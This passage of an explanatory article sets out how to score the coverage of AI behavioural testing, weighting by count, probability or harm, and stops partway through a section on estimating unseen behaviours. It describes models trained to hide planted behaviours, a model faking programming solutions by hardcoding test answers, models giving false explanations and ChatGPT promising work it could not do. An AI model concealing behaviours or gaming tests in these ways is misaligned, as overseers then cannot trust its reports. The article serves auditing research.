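# Behavioural coverage scored by count, by deployment probability and by harm

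## What a behavioural coverage score measures

A behavioural coverage score is the percentage of an AI model's behaviour that people have found. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Testers look for unplanned behaviour before and after the model's release, such as inventing a source or deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. Their list is always incomplete, and a coverage score estimates how much is missing by comparing the list with everything the model would do.

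Good and Toulmin (1956), in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, asked what proportion of an animal population belongs to the species found in a sample. Ecologists still use this quantity, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing, where the species are the different things a program does when a tester feeds it inputs. For an AI model, the share of behaviours covered can be calculated by counting each distinct behaviour equally, by weighting behaviours by how likely they are to occur in use, or by weighting them by how much harm they do, and the results can differ greatly.

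### The basic terms

A *behaviour* is a kind of thing the model does, described so that a human or machine judge can decide whether an output shows it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats a behaviour as a yes-or-no function of the output; one of its examples is giving successful instructions for making chlorine gas. Many behaviours are more mundane. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and another in which it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. How finely to divide such cases into separate behaviours is disputed.

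The *repertoire* is the set of all behaviours the model would show under some input in scope, including those nobody has seen. Animal behaviour researchers use the word in much the same way. *Patterns of Technical Variation in Chimpanzee Termite Fishing Behavior* estimated how many new elements of technique each further observation of a chimpanzee would add. For 9 of 17 animals the cumulative curve had flattened, and the paper assumed that most of their repertoire had been seen, though rare elements might still be missing. A model with access to a user's email can do things that it cannot do in a plain chat window, so a coverage score means little until the tester has fixed which inputs are in scope.

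The *deployment distribution* is the probability distribution over the inputs a model receives in real use. A behaviour's deployment probability, p, is the chance that a randomly chosen interaction shows that behaviour. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Jones and colleagues therefore define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Averaging this over the deployment distribution gives p. If one query in a hundred is of a risky type, a tenth of the responses to those queries show the behaviour, and no other query produces it, then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

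*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. Fabricated facts were the most frequent, at 322 per 100,000 assistant turns. The least frequent was evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model took the conversation for a test, at 2.2 per 100,000.

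*Severity* is the harm done by one occurrence of a behaviour. Sheahan had AI judges grade it from 0 to 7. Such a scale is good enough for sorting cases, but a harm-based coverage score multiplies severity by probability, so it needs a scale on which a behaviour of severity 10 is ten times as bad as one of severity 1.

Finally, a *search method* is any procedure that looks for behaviours. The simplest is to sample traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version in which the developer takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and searches the new replies for problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes methods that work through inputs and outputs as behavioural, and distinguishes them from methods that examine a model's internals. Other methods alter the model. *Uncovering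 Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited set of parameters further on a small fixed dataset can reveal hidden behaviours without a search for the prompts that trigger them, at least in controlled settings. One can score any of these methods if it produces a list of behaviours found. Whether a behaviour must also be explained before it counts as found is a separate question.

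### One formula, three weights

All three scores come from the same formula. Give every behaviour a weight, then divide:

coverage = total weight of the behaviours found ÷ total weight of all behaviours in the repertoire

If every weight is 1, the result is *count-based coverage*, the number of behaviours found divided by the number in the repertoire. If the weight is p, the result is *probability-weighted coverage*, the share of deployment probability that belongs to behaviours already found. If the weight is p times severity, which is the behaviour's *expected harm* per interaction, the result is *risk-weighted coverage*, the share of expected harm that belongs to behaviours already found. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). It doesn't specify how to combine them, and multiplication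 is the simplest way.

Ecologists have long used the first two weights. *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration* (Chazdon, Norden and colleagues, 2023) applied both to yearly tree surveys of eight one-hectare plots in Costa Rica. When every species was weighted equally, the surveys of old-growth forest had found about 80% of the species on average, and those of regrowing forest had found a smaller share. When each species was weighted by its number of trees, nearly every survey scored above 95%, because the missing species had few trees.

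The gap can be much wider. In *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, Kortmann, Chao and colleagues (2025) imagine a community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals, and a hundred others make up 0.05% each. A sample of three individuals, one from each dominant species, covers 95% of the community by individuals and about 3% by species.

Chazdon and colleagues use a third weight, the square of a species' abundance, which tilts the score further towards common species. Weighting by harm, by contrast, can tilt the score towards common behaviours or very rare ones, depending on the model, because severity has no fixed relation to frequency.

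### An invented repertoire

The following example is of the same kind but adds harm. Its repertoire of 1,109 behaviours is invented, because nobody has listed the whole repertoire of a real model, and its figures are round so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

| Group | Number of behaviours | Probability of each | Severity of each | Probability of the group | Expected harm of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
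| Common | 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Uncommon | 99 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Rare, ordinary | 999 | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.000999 | 0.00999 |
| Rare, catastrophic | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Total | 1,109 | | | 1 | 1.109 |

The common behaviours, such as summarising a document, are harmless. One unit of severity is the harm from one occurrence of an uncommon behaviour. Total expected harm is about 1.109 units per interaction, and the single catastrophic behaviour accounts for 1 unit, or about 90%.

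For simplicity, we assume that every interaction shows exactly one behaviour, so the probabilities add up to 1. Böhme distinguishes this case from one where a single input belongs to several species. Real conversations are often of the second kind, since one reply can both flatter the user and invent a fact. The probabilities then add up to more than 1. The formula still works, but probability-weighted coverage no longer equals the chance that the next interaction shows a behaviour already on the list.

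The frequencies are plausible. An uncommon behaviour occurs 100 times in 100,000 interactions, close to the 110 per 100,000 turns that Williams and colleagues measured for disallowed sexual content. The rare ones, at one in a million, are harder to compare with measured rates because current sampling cannot reach them. OpenAI does not expect its simulated deployments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. The severity of the catastrophe is arbitrary, and changing it would change the example considerably. With a severity of 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, the catastrophic behaviour would account for about 8% of expected harm.

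Suppose a search finds only the ten common behaviours. Its count-based coverage is 10 ÷ 1,109, or 0.9%. Its probability-weighted coverage is 10 × 0.09, or 90%. Its risk-weighted coverage is 0%, since none of the ten does any harm. A search that found only the catastrophic behaviour would score 0.09% by count, 0.0001% by probability and about 90% by harm.

A more realistic search is a random sample of 10,000 interactions. On average, each common behaviour appears 900 times in such a sample and each uncommon one ten times, and the chance of missing at least one of these 109 behaviours is under half a percent. The thousand rare behaviours have a combined probability of 0.001, so about ten of the interactions contain one, usually a different one each time. The chance that the catastrophic behaviour is among them is about 1%. A typical sample therefore contains all 109 common and uncommon behaviours,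 plus ten ordinary rare ones that appear once each.

That makes 119 behaviours, so count-based coverage is 10.7%. Probability-weighted coverage is 99.9%. Risk-weighted coverage is 8.9%, nearly all of it from the uncommon behaviours. The tester has seen almost everything users will ordinarily meet, but has missed the one behaviour that accounts for most of the harm. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about a thousand times daily.

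### The unseen part of the denominator

These percentages are exact only because the repertoire is invented. A tester with the same 10,000 interactions would have a list of 119 behaviours and a tally for each, and would not know that 990 others exist. The denominator includes those 990, so the tester has to estimate their total weight from a sample that contains none of them. How hard this is depends on whether behaviours are weighted by count, deployment probability or harm.

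The tester needs the number of unseen behaviours to calculate count-based coverage, but can learn little about it from the sample. If the thousand rare behaviours were replaced with 100,000 behaviours, each a hundred times rarer, their combined probability would still be 0.001, and a sample of 10,000 would still contain about ten of them, each seen once. The tester's data would look the same, but count-based coverage would be about 0.1% instead of 10.7%.

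Böhme's main example shows how an estimate of coverage can be too high. A fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many automatically generated inputs, counted the distinct paths those inputs took through an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6% of those it could reach, which implies a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours it had found about 150 more, and the estimate had risen to 97.9%, which implies a total of only about 5,200. By the end of a week it had found 5,392 paths, more than the total implied by the second estimate. This fuzzer steers towards new paths, which makes estimation harder than it would be with random sampling. Chazdon and colleagues treat their estimates of the total number of species as lower bounds, so the 80% for old-growth forest is an upper bound.

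Probability-weighted coverage is easier to estimate. When each interaction shows exactly one behaviour, the denominator is 1 whatever the repertoire contains, and the only unknown is the combined probability of the unseen behaviours, however many there are. Kortmann and colleagues draw the same contrast for insects: the true number of species usually cannot be estimated accurately from a sample, but the share of individuals that belong to the sampled species can.

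Risk-weighted coverage requires the most information, because the tester needs to know the severity of behaviours that nobody has observed. Suppose the catastrophic behaviour had the same severity, 10, as the other rare ones. Total expected harm would fall from 1.109 to 0.109, and the risk-weighted coverage of the same sample would rise from 8.9% to 90.9%. The tester could not tell from the 10,000 interactions which of the two models they had tested. Estimating this score therefore requires something besides the sample, such as a judgement about what the model is capable of or a search aimed at severe behaviours.

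One solution is to fix a list of behaviours in advance and report how many of them the tests address. This gives the score a definite denominator, but it includes only behaviours somebody has already thought of. Williams and colleagues checked their list of 20 categories against about 700,000 turns of real traffic and found no new kind of misalignment. Assuming there were at most ten new kinds to find, and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out any single new kind with a frequency of about 0.003% or more. Each of the thousand rare behaviours in the invented repertoire, including the catastrophic one, has a frequency of 0.0001%, which is too low for the audit to rule out.

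## What counts as finding or explaining a behaviour

In the invented example, a behaviour counted as found if it appeared once in a sample of 10,000 interactions. A stricter tester might also require knowing what the behaviour is, when it will occur again, or what inside the model produces it. The same search then usually scores lower, whichever weights the formula uses.

### Four standards of success

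An error by Google's Gemma-3-27B model shows how the standards differ. Its explanation of an animation script gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the model made this error.

The weakest standard is *observation*, which requires one output that shows the behaviour, here a single response with the wrong range. *Naming* requires a correct description, for instance that the model mistakes the parameter called "max" for the upper limit of the output. *Prediction* requires the tester to say which new inputs will produce the behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, as expected if the names had misled the model. *Mechanism* requires the tester to identify the internal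 computation that produces the behaviour. They do not attempt this, and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the input can test.

### Partial credit

A score can take several standards into account if each behaviour receives a credit between 0 and 1 for how well the tester has found or explained it:

coverage = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

Both sums run over the whole repertoire, and a behaviour that nobody has found gets a credit of 0. If every credit is either 0 or 1, this is the formula from the previous section.

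Suppose the tester in the invented example can predict when each of the ten common behaviours will occur, has correct names for the 99 uncommon ones, and has a single unexplained instance of each of the ten rare ones. If a prediction earns a credit of 1, a name 0.5 and an instance 0.2, count-based coverage is (10 × 1 + 99 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 1,109, or 5.5%, down from 10.7%. Risk-weighted coverage falls from 8.9% to 4.5%. Probability-weighted coverage falls only from 99.9% to 95.0%, because the common behaviours account for most of the probability and are also the easiest to study.

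The credits of 0.5 and 0.2 are arbitrary, and anyone publishing a score would need to state the credits they used. If a search succeeds on the same behaviour only some of the time, a less arbitrary credit is the share of repeated runs that succeed. To calculate that share, the tester has to know the right answer in advance.

### Naming planted behaviours

Researchers know which hidden behaviour a model has if they plant it themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned their behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown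 it.

The trained models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to conceal it. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used only examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. There are two ways of planting each behaviour and two of concealing it, so each behaviour has four versions, for 56 models in total.

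An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and an AI judge decided whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts for every pairing of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
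| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply that the agent has begun. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without that help, agents never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

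Each behaviour has the same number of versions, so the figures in the table are count-based coverage scores for the 14 planted behaviours, where the credit for each behaviour is the share of attempts that succeeded.

The benchmark applies the naming standard leniently, since one good guess in ten is enough. An auditor of a real model would have ten suspicions and no list of correct answers to check them against. The benchmark also does not penalise wrong guesses, although some tools encourage them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

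Some of the failures show that observing a behaviour is easier than naming it. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, so the search succeeded by the observation standard, but agents mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy and failed to identify the planted behaviour.

*AuditBench* also tested white-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained to conceal it by supervised fine-tuning, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The average success rate across all tools ranged from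 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

Researchers who plant behaviours know how many there are to find, so they don't have to estimate how many remain unseen. This applies only to the planted behaviours. Llama already had quirks before the researchers trained it, and an agent that reported one of those got no credit.

The disadvantage of planting behaviours is that they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviour in several ways. They used three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, and seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models trained to have the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with four white-box tools. How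 well the tools worked still varied substantially with the training method.

One of the seven methods mixed the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise. This often produced models that were harder to interpret than models trained on the behaviour afterwards. Models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's transcripts were generally much harder still. A success rate on planted behaviours depends partly on how they were planted, so *AuditBench*'s 58% shouldn't be read as the share of natural behaviours an auditor would find.

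### Predicting natural behaviours

Natural behaviours have no answer key, so Karvonen and colleagues test prediction instead. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 searches the responses for unexpected behaviour. It then runs 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses.

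Each experiment can be turned into a claim that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought those edits were promising enough to try.

A second AI model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder lists the concepts that appear to be active.

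None of the tools helped. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools, respectively. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

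The tools usually identified both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why such tools do better on planted behaviours. Narrow training leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt.

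The study does not test steering. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The study also covers only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses to their prompt. This is a minimum elicitation probability, so behaviours that are rare in deployment can still qualify, but those that appear only occasionally in response to many prompts are excluded. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, a batch of 30 contains no instance of it about three times in four, and noise would hide the effect of an edit.

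Looking inside a model may be more useful when the model gives a false account of itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examined this with 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Each copy learned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, using a hidden rule that depended on only one to four of them. In the paper's illustration, the decision whether to violate a safety policy depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is off and the estimated risk. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation.

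For each model, an AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table gives its average accuracy.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
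| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to the decision. It added about four or five points to the accuracy of an agent that saw only the decisions. Sparse autoencoders and other tools that did not use gradients this way gave no reliable benefit. Their scores depended mostly on which field was being measured and little on whether the model used it.

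*Pando* also gives partial credit for identifying the right fields, through an F1 score that penalises both missing and wrong fields. On the hardest rules, with four relevant fields and no trained explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The agent had learned much more about which fields the decision depended on, but still could not work out the exact thresholds it needed to predict well. A coverage score would therefore show a much larger gain from the tool if it based credit on F1 rather than accuracy.

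### Scores that average over text

Researchers who study mechanisms often report how well they have reconstructed a model's activations, without listing any behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained for this purpose. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define the usual score as follows:

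explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Both averages run over a sample of text, so the score already weights features by frequency. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature that should be active on a fraction ρ of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and this adds a squared error of e on each of those tokens. The average error then rises by ρ × e. Omitting a feature that is active on one token in a hundred therefore raises the average error 10,000 times as much as omitting an equally strong one that is active on one token in a million.

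The same is true of *loss recovered*. To calculate it, researchers replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains. If a missing feature increases the prediction loss by 5 units on one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005. A feature involved only in a rare catastrophic behaviour could be missing from the dictionary without noticeably changing either score.

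Explained variance depends on the size of activations as well as how often they occur, so it is not quite a probability-weighted score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few very large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary could explain 99.96% of the total variance and still leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Activation size is a kind of severity weight, but it has no particular relation to harm.

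Korznikov and colleagues tested how many features an autoencoder can miss while still scoring well. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of which were active thousands of times as often as others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, in each case mainly the most frequent. Recovery could also be poor when all features were equally common. In a second test with such features, one design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

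Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had part of the network fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on feature interpretability, at 0.87 against 0.90. So a feature with a plausible label is weak evidence that someone has identified part of the model's mechanism.

Researchers have known for some time that a concept's frequency is linked to its presence in a dictionary. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which larger dictionaries captured increasingly rare concepts. *Position* (2025), which argues that features should be consistent across training runs, found that autoencoders learn frequent features more reproducibly, and that this correlation is stronger in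 larger dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an autoencoder did not learn a feature for purple underparts because too few birds in a collection of photographs had them.

The same paper found that even an untrained autoencoder matches more of the annotated concepts as its dictionary grows. A larger dictionary can therefore appear to cover more concepts without having learned any.

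Vafaii and colleagues explain why rare features are hard to learn. During ordinary training, the average correction to an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active, so an error in a rare feature shrinks more slowly than the same error in a common one. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the corrections to compensate. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than the other methods compared. It also did better on activations from Gemma-2-2B, but those tests measured how well features detect and control chosen concepts, not how many rare features are still missing.

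Even when the dictionary contains a relevant feature, someone still has to connect it to a behaviour. One of the *AuditBench* models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the behaviour.

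## Counting distinct behaviours

Count-based coverage needs only the number of behaviours the search found and the number the repertoire contains. The tester can take the size of the repertoire from a closed list written before the search began, or estimate it from what the search found. Either way, the score depends on what counts as a distinct behaviour.

### Closed lists

The list can be very short. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that searches for prompts that make language models fail. Its coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, that the search activates. A search that activates each category once scores the same as one that activates each a thousand times. The paper also reports a novelty score, because a red-teaming system should discover failures that no fixed test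 suite contains.

A longer list separates searches better. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 37 behaviours that matter for alignment.

| Category | Behaviours | Test scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8 | 217 | Resisting the urge to please, not underperforming on purpose |
| Safety | 5 | 104 | Protecting personal information, using tools safely |
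| Non-manipulation | 8 | 239 | Not exploiting emotional vulnerability |
| Robustness | 3 | 75 | Respecting the precedence of instructions |
| Corrigibility | 5 | 103 | Responding appropriately to shutdown |
| Scheming | 8 | 166 | Not seeking power, not gaming rewards |

They chose the entries from recorded AI incidents, experience of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the safety literature, including developers' documents. They prioritised behaviours that can be measured in a conversation and that affect users.

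A tester who ran all 904 scenarios would cover all 37 entries and score 100%, but the list omits much of what a model does. It leaves out harmless work such as summarising a document, which is reasonable for an alignment test. It also has no entry for the behaviour of the *AuditBench* model that grew peppier as a conversation went on. Gemma's tendency to trust misleading parameter names would fit only under "providing truthful information", together with every other factual error, so the score would not show that a tester had discovered it. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their scenarios may miss failures that emerge only in deployment or that require expertise they lack. The scenarios are also all in English and mainly reflect Western norms.

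Some entries overlap. The list has both "privacy" and "privacy protection", and both "autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy", so it gives some behaviours nearly double weight.

A grid extends a closed list by crossing it with a second one. If a tester crosses the 37 behaviours with four settings, such as chat, coding, email and web browsing, the denominator becomes 148 cells. The grid can show a gap that the plain list does not, for instance that nobody has tested privacy in the email setting. But some cells may be impossible to fill. A prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, cannot occur in a product that does not let users write any of the reply. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, describe the same difficulty in software testing, where a sensible-looking class of inputs can turn out to be empty.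 They assume that the tester has removed all such classes. With a language model, it is hard to tell whether a cell is empty or just difficult to fill.

### Open repertoires

In an open count, the tester starts with a blank list and adds an entry whenever an output shows a behaviour not yet on it. This method can record behaviours the tester didn't expect, but it can't show what fraction of all possible behaviours has been found, because the total is unknown.

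*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates three questions about what remains unseen: how many kinds exist in total, how many new ones a further sample of a given size will reveal, and what the combined probability of the unseen kinds is. Count-based coverage requires the total number of kinds, which is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate from a sample.

The rate at which a list of distinct behaviours grows might indicate how many there are in total. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that, within one field of application, the number of recurring failure modes of a language model grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. Each tenfold increase in observed failures would then add at most about the same number of modes. The paper does not claim to have proved this, and notes that the obvious test, counting the modes in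 subsamples of different sizes, has not yet been done.

The invented repertoire grows differently. A sample of 10,000 interactions contains 119 behaviours, a sample of 100,000 contains about 204 and a sample of a million about 741. The first tenfold increase adds 85 behaviours and the second adds 537, but a tester who stopped at 10,000 interactions would have no sign that growth speeds up.

### When two outputs show the same behaviour

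Deciding what counts as one behaviour, known as individuation, can change a count-based score even when the tester has found nothing new. Suppose the tester who has found 119 of 1,109 behaviours divides "summarising a document" into ten behaviours, one for each type of document, and the sample contains all ten. The score rises from 10.7% to 11.4% (128 ÷ 1,118). If the tester instead divides each of the ten common behaviours into a hundred, and the sample contains all of them, the score rises to about 53%.

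Merging behaviours can have an even larger effect. If the tester treats the 999 ordinary rare behaviours as variants of a single one, the same sample of 10,000 interactions contains 110 of 111 behaviours, or 99%.

The weighted scores are less sensitive because the parts of a behaviour share its weight. Splitting a found behaviour into parts that the sample also contains changes neither probability-weighted nor risk-weighted coverage. The merger that raises the count-based score from 10.7% to 99% raises the risk-weighted score only from 8.9% to 9.8%. However, if the tester also merged the catastrophic behaviour into that group, risk-weighted coverage would rise to 100% even though nobody had observed that behaviour. Behaviours of very different severity therefore need separate entries.

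Frankl and colleagues argue that there is no correct way to divide up software faults. A standard glossary defines a fault as the part of a program that causes a failure. In practice, when a program fails on some inputs, a programmer changes it until it succeeds on them, and people then describe the fault by what the programmer changed. But infinitely many other changes would have had the same effect on those inputs, and they may have different effects on other inputs. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore report different sets of faults, or even different numbers of them.

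Frankl and colleagues define a *failure region*, their closest precise substitute for a fault, as a set of failing inputs that some change fixes exactly. Testers still can't use failure regions to determine how many faults there are, because if one change fixes one set of failures and another fixes a second set, a clever programmer can always write a third that fixes both. Frankl and colleagues recommend saying only which failures each change removes, without trying to identify the "real" bugs. For their own calculations, they have to assume that every tester fixes exactly the same region after a given failure, which they consider unrealistic in many cases of interest.

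Counting the behaviours of AI models avoids part of this problem, because testers define a behaviour by a description rather than a repair. Two judges who agree on a description can often agree on whether an output fits it. But testers have as much choice over descriptions as over repairs. Gemma's error could count as "gives the wrong range for this function", "misreads functions with misleading parameter names" or "relies on labels over the code". All three may be accurate, but a tester who uses descriptions as narrow as the first will count the same habit many times.

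*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how much the rule matters. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, produced 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. The researchers built 812 versions of the program from its development history and ran every crashing input on each version to find which code change stopped each crash.

| What makes a crash a new bug | Bugs counted |
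|---|---|
| It follows a new pattern of executed code | 57,044 |
| It has a new stack hash, based on the last three function calls | 595 |
| A different code change fixes it | 9 |

The rule also affected the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL by the first rule, a highly significant difference. By the last rule, it found only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference was not quite significant.

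Even the count of nine depended on judgement, as Frankl and colleagues would expect. One code change had imported a batch of repairs from another project, and the researchers split it by hand into five bugs. If they had counted it as one, the total would have been five instead of nine.

### Making counts comparable

One response is to accept that the divisions are arbitrary and have everyone use the same ones. Two testers who both score their coverage against a fixed taxonomy, such as Petrova and Burden's list, can compare results even if another list would have been just as good. However, their scores will leave out any behaviour that isn't on the list.

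Similar scores across models are not enough reason to merge two entries in such a list, because the behaviours can still be distinct. Petrova and Burden report a correlation of 0.93 between deception and strategic deception, which sound alike. But the highest correlation, 0.94, is between deception and a plainly different behaviour, boundary erosion, which is the gradual escalation of inappropriate requests. Most pairs of behaviours were positively correlated, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variance between models. A high correlation may therefore mean only that some models are better behaved in general.

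For an open repertoire, the tester can use a clustering rule that a machine applies uniformly to every output. *FunFuzz* (2026), which uses a language model to generate test programs for compilers, reduces each crash to a fingerprint and counts the distinct fingerprints. In one comparison on the GCC compiler, it found 14 unique failures, while two other fuzzers found nine and five. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) counts the distinct meanings among a language model's answers. Its calculations suggest that ten answers are often too few, because if there are more than four possible meanings with a typical skewed distribution, at least one will probably not appear.

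A clustering rule makes a count repeatable, but not necessarily right. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had directly tested stack hashing's assumption that similar crashes have similar causes. The cxxfilt experiment suggests that the assumption is only loosely true. About 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug, and one bug had no hash of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per hash might have missed it.

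A more cautious approach is to report the count at several levels of detail. Some fuzzers already calculate a coarse hash from function names alone and a fine one that includes line numbers. A behavioural tester could likewise report coverage of Petrova and Burden's six categories, 37 behaviours and 904 scenarios. Readers could then see whether the ranking of search methods changes between levels. If one method leads at every level, its lead probably does not depend on how the tester divided the behaviours.

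### Estimating the total with Chao1

Once the tester has settled on a rule, they still have to estimate the number of unseen behaviours. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that abundant species carry almost no information about how many species are unseen, because any sample will include the abundant ones. Nearly all the information comes from species that appear only a few times in a sample, so estimators concentrate on *singletons*, which appear exactly once, and *doubletons*, which appear exactly twice.

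The best-known estimator, Chao1, takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984. If f₁ is the number of singletons and f₂ the number of doubletons, then:

estimated total = number observed + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

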